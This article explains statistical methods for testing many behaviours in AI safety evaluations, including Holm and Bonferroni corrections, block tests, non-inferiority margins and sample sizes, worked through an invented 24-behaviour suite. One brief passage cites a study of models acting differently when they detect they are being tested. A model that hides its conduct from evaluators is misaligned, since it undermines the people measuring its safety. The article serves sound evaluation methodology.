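# Hierarchical testing of grouped hypotheses in AI safety evaluation

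## Why testing many behaviours produces false findings

Hierarchical testing limits the risk of mistaking chance results for findings when an analyst runs many statistical tests on one set of data. The analyst sorts the questions into groups, tests each group as a whole, and tests single questions only in groups with a significant result. Statisticians developed the methods largely for drug trials and genetics. Safety evaluations of AI models raise the same problem, because a typical evaluation gives a model many prompts and counts its failures on many kinds of conduct, such as giving weapons advice or deceiving the user. Each kind of conduct is called a *behaviour*, and the prompts and behaviours of one evaluation together make up a *suite*.

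Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, shows how many behaviours one evaluation can measure. For each model in the comparison, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model probed its conduct in a simulated scenario. A judge model then scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions, from fraud to sycophancy. The charts compare the scores with those of earlier models and include 95% confidence intervals (ranges that would cover the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions). If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, two in forty will miss it on average, and the chart cannot show which ones. Anthropic also left one audit observation out of the card because it was "within noise". That is sensible for a single result, but interpreting several dozen requires estimating how much noise to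 expect in the whole set.

### One behaviour, one test

The example throughout is an invented suite of 24 behaviours, divided into four blocks of six, with 200 prompts per behaviour. The evaluator wants to know whether a new model is worse than the old one on any of these behaviours. Block A includes weapons advice, and block B includes deceiving the user. Real data are less even than this, but the even numbers keep the arithmetic short.

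| Block | Behaviours | Old model: failures on each | New model: failures on each | One-sided p-value for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 0.058 |
| B, C and D | 6 per block | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.5 |

The *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test can reject. For weapons advice alone, it is that the new model's true failure rate is no higher than the old model's. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates are equal.

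The two models failed on 28 of 400 prompts, a pooled rate of 0.07. If both models share that rate and the 400 answers are independent, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.0255. The observed difference is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, or 1.57 standard errors. The test is one-sided because only a worse new model counts as evidence against the null, so the p-value is the area under a normal curve beyond that point, about 0.058.

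Before seeing the data, the evaluator also fixes a *level* α, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null if the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, or false alarm. Failing to reject a false null is a Type II error, and *power* is the probability of rejecting the null when a rise of a stated size exists. All this requires a *valid* p-value, a condition that Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, write as P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every true null and every α from 0 to 1. So if weapons advice has not got worse, its p-value is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and at or below 0.01 at most 1% of the time.

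The p-value for weapons advice is 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evaluator cannot conclude from this that the new model is as safe as the old one. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, warns that a test can fail to reject a false null hypothesis simply because the sample was too small.

### Many behaviours, many chances of a false alarm

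Suppose a new model behaves the same as the old one, and an evaluator tests 100 behaviours for a difference, each at a significance level of 0.05. Each test has a 0.95 probability of avoiding a false alarm, so if the tests are independent, the probability that all 100 avoid one is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 0.99. Bowers, Kim and Chen (2026) make the same calculation in *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* for a policy experiment with 100 separate groups of participants.

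False findings can be a problem even with far fewer than 100 tests. The FDA starts from a 2.5% chance of a false favourable result on one endpoint (an outcome that a trial measures). If the endpoints are independent, the chance of at least one such result is about 5% for two endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Correlation between endpoints may reduce this increase but does not eliminate it. If the invented suite's 24 behaviours were each tested at 0.05 and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 0.71.

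The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in a defined set of tests. For a safety team, it is the chance of reporting at least one deterioration that never happened.

A procedure can control the FWER weakly or strongly. *Weak control* at 0.05 limits the FWER to 5% only when every null is true, which in the example means that the new model is no worse on any of the 24 behaviours. *Strong control* limits it to 5% "under any configuration of true and false null hypotheses" (*Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*).

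An evaluator who wants to name particular behaviours as worse needs strong control, because weak control limits false alarms only when no behaviour has got worse. Suppose she first runs one valid test of the whole suite at 0.05 and, if it rejects, tests all 24 behaviours at 0.05 each. If nothing has got worse, the first test stops the procedure at least 95% of the time, so the FWER is at most 5% and she has weak control. But if weapons advice alone has become so much worse that the first test nearly always rejects, the other 23 behaviours are nearly always tested too, with no correction for the number of tests. If those tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among them is 1 − 0.95^23, or about 0.69. She would be right about weapons advice, but her colleagues may spend weeks looking for a fault in the model's honesty that does not exist.

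### Bonferroni, Holm and what they cost

The Bonferroni method gives strong control of the FWER by comparing each p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests. In the invented suite of 24 behaviours, with α = 0.05, each p-value must be at most 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the FWER is at most 24 × 0.05/24 = 0.05. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another.

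Sture Holm's 1979 procedure improves on the Bonferroni correction without adding assumptions. The evaluator orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on up to α, rejecting each null until a p-value exceeds its threshold. If four behaviours have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, and α is 0.05, Bonferroni compares all four with 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and rejects only the first null. Holm compares them with 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and rejects the first three.

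The relaxation still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. Suppose k of the m nulls are true. Before the procedure rejects its first true null, it can have rejected at most the m − k false ones, so the threshold at that point is at most α/k. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the k true nulls to have a p-value at or below α/k. Each does so with probability at most α/k, and the k probabilities add up to at most α.

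Neither method finds anything in the invented suite. The smallest p-value is 0.058, far above 0.0021, so Holm's procedure stops at its first step. Even without correction, 0.058 would miss the 0.05 threshold. One more failure on weapons advice, 19 instead of 18, would have lowered the p-value to 0.041, which passes the uncorrected threshold but not the corrected one. To reach significance under Bonferroni, the new model would have had to fail on 27 of the 200 prompts (13.5%).

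The Bonferroni correction reduces the test's power. For example, two models might have true failure rates of 5% and 9% on weapons advice. Rejection at the 0.05 level requires an observed difference of 1.645 standard errors, or 4.2 percentage points. This is slightly more than the true difference of 4 points, so the test detects the difference about 47% of the time. Rejection at the Bonferroni level of 0.0021 requires 2.865 standard errors, or 7.3 points, and the test detects the difference about 10% of the time. Reaching 80% power at that level would take roughly 1,120 prompts per behaviour for each model, compared with about 500 for a single test at 0.05.

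Bowers and colleagues found a similar loss in simulated data based on the Detroit Promise Program, an education programme at five community colleges. They simulated a moderate effect in nine of 44 groups of students. The Hommel adjustment, which is more powerful than the related Holm adjustment, detected at least one of the nine in only 8.5% of 10,000 simulations.

Some AI evaluators already use these corrections. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models act differently when tested in Indic languages, also tests whether refusal rates change across five cues. It applies Holm separately to 24 such tests on harmful prompts and 24 on benign ones, so the smallest p-value in each set is compared with the same 0.0021 threshold as in the invented suite. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) examines how the language of separate parts of a prompt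 affects refusal. On the 190 items it retained, the comparisons in its primary analysis were not significant after Holm correction. The effect may be absent or too small for the data to detect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies for handling p-values, from no correction to several that use resampling.

Most of the field does not yet choose among corrections for multiple testing, because it rarely uses statistical tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

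### Blocks and trees

Bonferroni and Holm treat the 24 behaviours as a list, without using the evaluator's knowledge that the six in block A belong together. The failure rate rose by the same amount on all six. Any one of these rises could easily be luck, but six at once are harder to dismiss, at least if the prompts for different behaviours do not all share the same flaw. Across the block, the new model failed on 108 of 1,200 prompts and the old one on 60.

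A *block* is a group of behaviours that the evaluator tests together using one summary statistic, such as the total number of failures. The null hypothesis for a block is an *intersection hypothesis*: all the nulls in the group are true. For block A, this means that none of the six behaviours got worse. The blocks form part of a *tree*, with the whole suite at the root, the four blocks below it and the 24 single behaviours as leaves. The evaluator starts at the root and moves down a branch only after rejecting the null above.

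Pooling gives each block test six times as many prompts as a test of one behaviour. It also leaves fewer tests to correct for, so with four blocks the Bonferroni level is 0.05/4 = 0.0125 instead of 0.0021. But rejecting the null for block A supports only the claim that at least one of its six behaviours got worse, without identifying which. Pooling can also hide a problem. If the new model gives more weapons advice but does better on the other five behaviours, the total may hardly change, and testing then stops before weapons advice is tested separately. Bowers and colleagues point out the same danger at the root of the tree, where strong positive and negative effects can cancel.

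The evaluator also has to define the blocks before seeing the results. Grouping the six worst scores into a block afterwards brings back the problem of false findings. Groupings that could be the basis for blocks often exist already. Anthropic, for example, presents its several dozen scores under headings such as misleading users and inappropriate uncooperative behaviour.

Hierarchical testing builds on closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel described in 1976. In closed testing, the analyst rejects a single null only after rejecting every intersection hypothesis that includes it. With 24 behaviours, more than eight million combinations include any one behaviour, such as weapons advice, so closed testing needs shortcuts, and Holm's procedure is one. Clinical trials have a natural order of questions, since secondary outcomes are tested after primary ones, and *On Procedures Controlling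 the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) traces hierarchical methods through trials, genomics and brain imaging. Mehrotra and Heyse applied one to clinical safety data in 2004. In genomics, where genes fall into sets, Goeman and Mansmann published a method for graphs of related hypotheses in 2008, the same year as Meinshausen's method for trees. Goeman and Solari then showed that Holm's procedure, closed testing and these newer methods all follow the same scheme of rejecting some hypotheses, resetting the thresholds for the rest, and repeating. Bowers and colleagues applied top-down testing to field experiments on public policy, where participants are grouped within sites and sites within districts, although a correction notice of August 2026 withdrew some of their results on strong control.

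## Stating the claim: harm, safety and the family of tests

Rejecting the null hypothesis for block A shows that at least one of its six behaviours got worse. Evaluators often want to show instead that a model is safe enough to release, but failing to reject this null hypothesis does not show that. They have to test a different null hypothesis, and which one they test determines whether they must correct for the number of tests and whether a block test is useful.

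A *claim of harm* is a claim that some behaviour got worse or exceeds a limit. Its null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong, so the data have to show a problem. A *claim of safety* is a claim that a behaviour, or every behaviour, is below a limit. Its null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the limit, so the data have to show that the rate is lower. With too few prompts, a test for harm misses real problems, while a test for safety fails to show that safe models are safe.

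Grouping suits claims of harm much better than claims of safety. Suppose a safe model must have a failure rate below 1% on each of the six behaviours in block A. The intersection hypothesis is then that all six rates are 1% or more, and rejecting it shows only that at least one is below 1%. A model that gives weapons advice on one request in ten could pass by doing well on any one of the other five behaviours.

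### Claiming that every behaviour is safe

To claim that all 24 behaviours are safe, the evaluator has to reject the hypothesis that at least one of them is at or above the limit. This hypothesis is the union of the single nulls, whereas the block null was their intersection. The *intersection-union test* rejects it only if the test of each single null rejects at the full level α. With α = 0.05, she runs each of the 24 tests at 0.05, without a Bonferroni or Holm correction, and makes the claim only if all 24 reject.

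The tests need no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the claim is false because the true rate for deceiving the user is 1% or more. The evaluator can then make the claim only if the test for deception rejects its true null, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 23 tests to reject as well cannot raise that probability. The bound holds for any number of behaviours and any correlation among them.

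Drug regulators use the same reasoning. Most generic drugs need evidence that they are practically equivalent to the brand-name product, and Berger and Hsu used intersection-union tests to unify the methods for showing this in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (1996). The intersection-union test is easy to confuse with the union-intersection test, which rejects if any one of its component tests does and therefore needs a correction for multiple testing. Berger addressed that confusion in a statistics blog exchange, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014).

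The distinction also appears in AI research. *CIVeX* (2026) proposes a check on an AI agent's actions for cases where several causal models of its environment are plausible. The check permits an action only if a lower confidence bound on its benefit is at least zero under all K models, and this rule needs no correction for multiple testing. A rule that permitted the action if the bound were at least zero under any one model would need to test each model at level α/K.

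More powerful tests of the same null exist, but *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that their rejection regions are not monotone. Better results can therefore turn a pass into a fail, which an evaluator would have trouble explaining to a regulator.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | How to test at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Something in block A got worse | None of the six got worse | One block test at 0.05 |
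| These named behaviours got worse | One null per behaviour: it did not get worse | Corrected tests, such as Holm |
| All 24 behaviours are below 1% | At least one is at or above 1% | 24 tests at 0.05, and all must pass |
| These named behaviours are below 1% | One null per behaviour: it is at or above 1% | Corrected tests, such as Holm |

The evaluator can claim that all 24 behaviours are safe without correcting for multiple tests, but only if every test passes. If 23 pass and one fails, she cannot claim instead, without a correction, that those 23 behaviours are safe. If she did, she would be certifying whichever behaviours happened to pass, and if all 24 true rates were at the limit and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 0.7. Certifying individual behaviours therefore requires a correction, unless she has ordered the claims by importance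 in advance.

In an example with the same number of tests, *StepCOPS* (2026) certifies minimum scores for 24 candidate language-model policies, with a 5% limit on the chance of any false certificate. Nine candidates meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0021. Holm's threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.05/15 = 0.00333, so the Holm procedure also certifies the tenth candidate, whose p-value is 0.002885. That candidate has the highest certified minimum score, so the choice of correction changes which policy is selected. The scores come from a jury of AI judges, and the guarantee does not cover whether those judges measure real harm.

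### Why a block average cannot replace the separate tests

A block's average failure rate can be below the 1% limit even when one of its behaviours exceeds that limit, so an evaluator who tests only the average to save prompts could miss that behaviour. Suppose that weapons advice has a true failure rate of 5% and the other five behaviours in block A have a rate of 0%. The average is (5 × 0 + 5)/6 = 0.83%, which is under the limit.

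Collecting more data makes the mistake more likely. With 20,000 prompts spread evenly over the block, a one-sided test at 0.05 would find the average below 1% about 79% of the time, and with many more prompts, almost always. That finding would be correct. But if the evaluator instead tests weapons advice separately with 299 prompts and allows no failures, a model with a 5% failure rate in that category passes less than once in four million attempts.

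The average is still a reasonable statistic for claims of harm, because if the average rate in a block rose, at least one rate in it must have risen.

### How many prompts a clean result needs

Suppose the evaluator sets a limit of 1% and allows no failures. If a behaviour's true rate is exactly 1%, the probability that n independent prompts produce no failures is 0.99^n. Any higher rate makes that result less likely, so a false pass is most probable at 1%, and 0.99^n is the p-value. She needs 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 prompts. The invented suite has only 200 prompts per behaviour, so even a result with no failures would give a p-value of 0.13.

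For separate certificates on 24 behaviours, the Bonferroni level is 0.05/24, and the same calculation gives 615 prompts per behaviour, about twice as many as for a single claim. The number of prompts per behaviour grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims, so 240 certificates would need 844 prompts each.

The claim about all behaviours together needs no correction, so 299 prompts per behaviour are enough to make it valid. But a good model will rarely pass. Suppose its true failure rate is 0.1% on every behaviour, a tenth of the limit. It has no failures in 299 prompts with probability 0.999^299 = 0.74. If the behaviours are independent, it passes all 24 tests with probability 0.74^24, or about 0.0008. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the suite's 7,176 prompts will produce about seven failures on average.

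The remedy is to use more prompts and tolerate a few failures. With 773 prompts per behaviour, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of failing three or fewer times, so the evaluator can pass any behaviour with up to three failures. The model with a true rate of 0.1% would then pass all 24 tests with probability 0.82. This takes 18,552 prompts instead of 7,176, and the evaluator has to set the number of tolerated failures before the run. Raising it from zero to one after seeing a single failure in 299 prompts would invalidate the test.

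### Which harm rates a clean result can certify

A 1% limit is far too loose for some behaviours. A model that helps with a biological weapon once in a hundred requests is not safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much we can conclude from tests that find no harm as the harm becomes rarer.

Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model's harm rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. The probability that n prompts produce no harmful responses is (1 − p)^n under the higher rate and (1 − p/2)^n under the lower one. After such a result, the odds that the model has the higher rate should be multiplied by the first probability divided by the second. For p = 1% and 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark of harmful requests, this ratio is about 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of nearly 14. At p = 0.1% the ratio is 0.77, and at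 p = 0.01% it is about 0.97, which barely changes the odds.

The first and third rows of the table below show Kaur's figures for a single harm category. The second row shows the Bonferroni calculation for 24 behaviours, using the same rates.

| Clean prompts needed per behaviour | 1% harm rate | 0.1% harm rate | 0.01% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false certificate below 5%, one behaviour | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
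| The same, for 24 separate certificates | 615 | 6,171 | 61,735 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The hundredfold standard comes from a decision rule. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, release makes sense only once the odds of the higher rate have fallen to 1 to 100. At a rate of 0.1%, 24 separate certificates take about 148,000 prompts in total. Kaur finds that if an evaluator is limited to 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. The evaluator then needs another kind of evidence or a procedure much better at drawing out the harm.

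Seven of the eight suites in the audit have at least the 299 prompts required for a 1% rate. The largest has 2,100, so none has the 2,995 required for a 0.1% rate. Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. These results concern only sample size, and they depend on assumed harm rates and independent prompts. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output at all.

Even the favourable result applies only to the suite as a whole. If an evaluator spread 520 prompts evenly over 24 behaviours, each would get about 22, and a clean result on 22 prompts rules out only failure rates above roughly 13%. Claims about a single behaviour depend on the number of prompts for that behaviour, which can be small even when the total is large.

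### Comparisons with an older model

Many evaluations have no absolute limit and compare a new model with the old one. A non-significant difference in such a comparison does not show that nothing got worse. In blocks B, C and D of the invented suite, each model failed on 10 of 200 prompts per behaviour, and the p-value was 0.5. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.0218, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is 1.645 × 0.0218 = 0.036. The data are therefore compatible with a rise from 5% to 8.6%, nearly as large as the rise the evaluator observed in block A.

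*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compression leaves a model almost unchanged, states, "Detection is not certification". If the evaluation is small enough, no difference is detectable, so a developer could appear to prove safety by running fewer prompts.

A *non-inferiority test* removes that incentive. Its null hypothesis is that the new product is worse than the old one by at least a margin M, which the analyst sets in advance. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) compares M with the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the difference. In the invented suite, all 18 behaviours in blocks B, C and D would fail the test with a margin of 2 percentage points, because the upper bound of 3.6 points exceeds the margin. If both models truly have a 5% failure rate, a test at a one-sided significance level of 0.05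 needs about 1,470 prompts per behaviour from each model to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple that number.

A new model can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse than the old one. The FDA's examples include a drug whose whole confidence interval lies on the wrong side of zero but inside the margin, which makes it both worse and non-inferior. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar case when it measured how the software around a model affects safety scores. It tested for equivalence, which requires the difference to lie within the margin in both directions, and set the margin at 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. One type of scaffold, ReAct, changed the overall score significantly after Holm correction (p = 0.017), but by less than 2 points. Of 12 comparisons on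 individual benchmarks, only four met the equivalence standard.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data defeats its purpose. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of tool-using models, tested five equivalence claims at 0.05/5 = 0.01 each, and all five differences fell within 7 points. But a reviewer had suggested the 7-point margin after the main results were in, so the paper presents the analysis as exploratory. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data would support and calls this an exclusion bound. The bound rules out larger effects, but it does not show that smaller ones are negligible. The same paper notes that changes below the bound can accumulate over repeated generations. A developer who allows 2 points per release could lose 10 points over five releases without failing any test, so comparing every release with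 one fixed reference model is safer.

Non-inferiority also depends on the test being able to reveal a problem, which the FDA calls assay sensitivity. If the older drug had no effect in a trial, finding that the new drug is about as good doesn't show that the new drug works. Similarly, if the prompts are too weak to make any model misbehave, every new model will appear non-inferior. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the harmful capability and reporting how often it succeeds. The FDA guidance concerns drug effectiveness and expressly makes no recommendations on testing drug safety this way, so it can't be cited as authority for AI safety testing, but its statistical argument still applies.

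### Certifying and flagging in fairness audits

Fairness auditors have already had to make both kinds of claim from one set of data. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) *certify* groups on which a model performs adequately and *flag* groups on which it performs badly, with a different error guarantee for each.

For certification, the method computes a bound on the model's performance in every group, so that all the bounds are correct at once with 95% probability in large samples. It resamples the data many times, records the largest scaled error across all groups each time, and takes the 95th percentile of those maxima as the allowance for error. Because it accounts for how the errors vary together, it can handle heavily overlapping groups. In one synthetic example, it gave valid bounds for 1,275 overlapping intervals of the data.

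For flagging, Cherian and Candès limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. They applied this to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for false positive rates at least 5 points above average, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. They accept this looser guarantee because they consider a false flag, which leads to more investigation, less serious than a false certificate of fairness, which may end it.

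Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, weigh false accusations against missed violations differently. A formal finding that a company has exceeded a permitted disparity can bring regulatory penalties, so they strictly control false accusations in that setting. They calibrate the test at the edge of the permitted range, where a false accusation is most likely. For early screening, they accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations.

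Safety teams also need to set the standard of evidence according to the consequences of an error. A loose standard is sensible for an internal flag on weapons advice, because a false alarm may waste a few days of checking. A public claim that a competitor's model has become more dangerous should meet a strict standard, and so should a release decision that relies on a certificate of safety.

### Choosing the family before seeing the results

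Every correction depends on the *family*, the set of tests over which the evaluator limits the error rate. If she treats the four blocks as separate families and corrects within each at 0.05, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the suite can reach 1 − 0.95^4 = 0.19 for independent blocks. If she runs the 24 behaviours in three languages with two system prompts, and would report a rise in any combination, the family has 144 tests. The FDA makes the same point about trials with one outcome but several doses, time points or subgroups. It also applies multiplicity requirements to safety outcomes whenever a trial formally tests them.

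*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, proposes that tests belong to the same family if the researchers could have picked out the best result from among them. The study applies the Holm correction across interventions compared with the same baseline, but leaves its primary contrast uncorrected because the researchers fixed that hypothesis in advance. The rule works well against selective reporting, but it is weaker when a study has many hypotheses fixed in advance. Twenty true null hypotheses tested at 0.05 still produce one false finding on average, even if nobody selects the best result.

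A developer who wants few reported harms benefits from a large family of tests, because the stricter correction hides more harms, but the same developer benefits from a small family when seeking separate certificates of safety. An evaluator should therefore write down the family before the run, along with the limit or margin, the direction of each test and the behaviours she will report. The simplest way to check the family is to draft the headline sentence for each possible result and count the tests that could have led to it.

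*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how much this decision matters. For a leaderboard of K models, it declares two families in advance, one comparing only neighbours (K − 1 tests) and one comparing all pairs (K(K − 1)/2 tests). With 24 models, the first family has 23 tests and the second has 276. In the paper's data on 40 pairs of models, a Bonferroni correction multiplied the required sample size by about 2.1. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, removed no findings for pairs more than 5 points apart.

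Flat corrections within chosen families are common in 2026 papers. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction such as "be friendly" changes other qualities of a model's answers. They applied the Holm correction to 156 pairs of qualities for each model and type of dialogue. But they chose pairs for follow-up experiments using an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. About eight of the 156 pairs would pass that threshold by chance if no instruction had any side effect. This is acceptable for screening, especially since the follow-up used separate messages.

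*Late but Valuable* (2026), on the value of model reasoning under deadlines, comes closer to an ordered scheme. It groups four main comparisons into a Bonferroni family, testing each at 0.0125, gives some other comparisons their own families at 0.05, and uses a prespecified hierarchy of primary tests in one experiment. It also acknowledges that its error control does not cover the choice of which studies to run next. The same limitation applies to any laboratory that designs each evaluation after seeing the results of the last.

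No laboratory appears to have published a hierarchical correction across a whole safety suite, although one could exist in a system card or in internal work. OpenAI's preregistered familywise claim in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) concerns new types of failure and does not use a tree of behaviours. Outsiders would struggle to add a hierarchical correction afterwards. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

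## Choosing the statistic that summarises a block

Before running a block test, the evaluator has to decide which behaviours to group and how to reduce their results to one number. If she makes both decisions before seeing any results, a poor choice reduces the test's power but does not cause more false alarms. She may then miss a deterioration that is obvious in the raw counts.

### Forming the blocks

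An evaluator who takes her blocks from a published list of harms can easily show that she did not draw them around the results. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its 5,694 prompts on a taxonomy of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The 314 finest categories average only about 18 prompts each, too few to say much about any one of them. The 45 categories average about 127 prompts each and the 16 about 356, so a test of a block at either of these levels is much more likely to detect a change.

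A legal taxonomy groups behaviours that regulators treat alike, but training may not affect those behaviours alike. When Zeng and colleagues tested 22 then-current models, nearly all mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many refused far less often when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information, even though hate speech is a single category at the 45-category level. These behaviours could still share a block, since a block test only needs them to change together, but their different failure rates are a reason to doubt that they will. A taxonomy can also miss new risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that AIR-Bench's developers accept that its categories need periodic updates but do not specify which risks might arise outside the institutions that wrote the rules. An evaluator can put behaviours that the taxonomy misses in a block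 of their own.

Some suites allow more than one grouping. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, sorts behaviours by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by function, such as whether the request comes with a realistic context. The evaluator has to choose one grouping in advance or count the tests from both.

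The best grouping depends on what changed between the two versions. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied models that send each token (a word or part of one) through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Running about two thirds of the usual experts, to speed up the model, lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by less than two points. But when the prompt told the model not to refuse, running fewer experts raised its rate of harmful answers from 46.6% to 65.0%. They traced most of the increase to the stage when the model processes the prompt and the first few tokens of its answer, where refusal usually begins. For a change like this, blocks defined by type of attack are probably more sensitive than blocks defined by subject.

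Severity matters too, because a pooled count gives every failure the same weight. Suppose five behaviours each rise from 10 to 18 failures in 200, as in block A of the invented suite. The pooled counts then differ by 3.51 standard errors. If the evaluator adds a sixth, trivial behaviour on which both models fail half the time, the difference falls to 2.34 standard errors, because the trivial failures add a lot of chance variation and no information about the serious ones.

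Scattering related behaviours across blocks can make failures even harder to detect. Suppose the evaluator had split block A's six behaviours across four blocks, with two in each of the first two blocks and one in each of the others. The failures would be the same, but the pooled p-values would be about 0.08 in the first two blocks and 0.23 in the others. No block would be significant at the 0.05 level, although the six behaviours together give overwhelming evidence.

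### Pooling the failures

The simplest block statistic is the difference between the two models' pooled failure rates. In block A, the new model failed on 108 of 1,200 prompts and the old model on 60, so the combined rate is 168/2,400 = 0.07. The standard error of the difference is √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/1,200 + 1/1,200)) = 0.0104. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by this gives z = 3.84, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.00006. Each behaviour alone had z = 1.57 and a p-value of 0.058. Pooling gives six times as many prompts, which multiplies z by √6, or 2.45.

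The same calculation for the whole suite compares 288 failures with 240, each out of 4,800 prompts. The combined rate is 0.055, the standard error is 0.00465 and the difference is 0.01, so z = 2.15 and p is about 0.016. This is still below a threshold of 0.05, but it is much weaker evidence than block A gives alone, because the other 18 behaviours add noise but no difference.

Pooling fails when some behaviours improve while others get worse. Suppose the new model fails only 12 times in block B, where the old model failed 60 times, and everything else stays the same. Both models then have 240 failures in total. The root z is 0, the p-value is 0.5 and testing stops, so the evaluator never reaches block A, where failures have nearly doubled. This pattern is plausible, since training a model to be more honest may well weaken its refusals.

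Using the smallest block p-value avoids this problem. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each of the four blocks and multiplies the smallest by four, which applies the Bonferroni correction at the root. Block A's p-value of about 0.00006 becomes about 0.00025 (calculated from the unrounded value), so the root test rejects its null hypothesis no matter how much block B has improved.

But this statistic is poor at detecting a small rise everywhere. If all 24 behaviours went from 10 failures to 12, the suite totals would again be 288 and 240, and the pooled root test would again give a p-value of 0.016. Each block would have 72 failures against 60, with a p-value of 0.14, which becomes 0.57 when multiplied by four to correct for the four blocks. The choice therefore depends on whether the evaluator expects a broad or a concentrated change, and she has to make it before seeing the results.

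### What the other statistics detect

Several other statistics combine the separate p-values of a block's behaviours. Fisher's method adds their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If the null hypotheses are all true and the tests are independent, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are tests. For block A, the statistic is −2 × 6 × ln 0.0585 = 34.1 on 12 degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of about 0.0007.

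The Simes method sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 6/1, the next by 6/2 and so on up to 6/6, and keeps the smallest product. The maximum statistic is the largest z among the six behaviours, and its p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a maximum at least that large. If the behaviours in block A are independent, this p-value is 1 − (1 − 0.0585)^6 = 0.30.

The table compares block A with an alternative in which weapons advice alone rises, from 10 failures to 30.

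| Block statistic | p-value if all six rise from 5% to 9% | p-value if one rises from 5% to 15% | Dependence it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled difference | 0.00006 | 0.041 | Needs independent answers |
| Fisher | 0.0007 | 0.033 | Needs independent tests |
| Simes | 0.058 | 0.0026 | Independence and many kinds of positive dependence |
| Smallest p-value × 6 | 0.35 | 0.0026 | Any |
| Maximum z | 0.30 | 0.0026 | Any, if permutation preserves it; figures here assume independence |

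Pooling is the most sensitive of the five to a broad change and the least sensitive to a concentrated one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found the same pattern in simulations of up to 20 benchmarks of different sizes. The pooled test detected a decline across all benchmarks most often, the maximum statistic was best when only one declined, and Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

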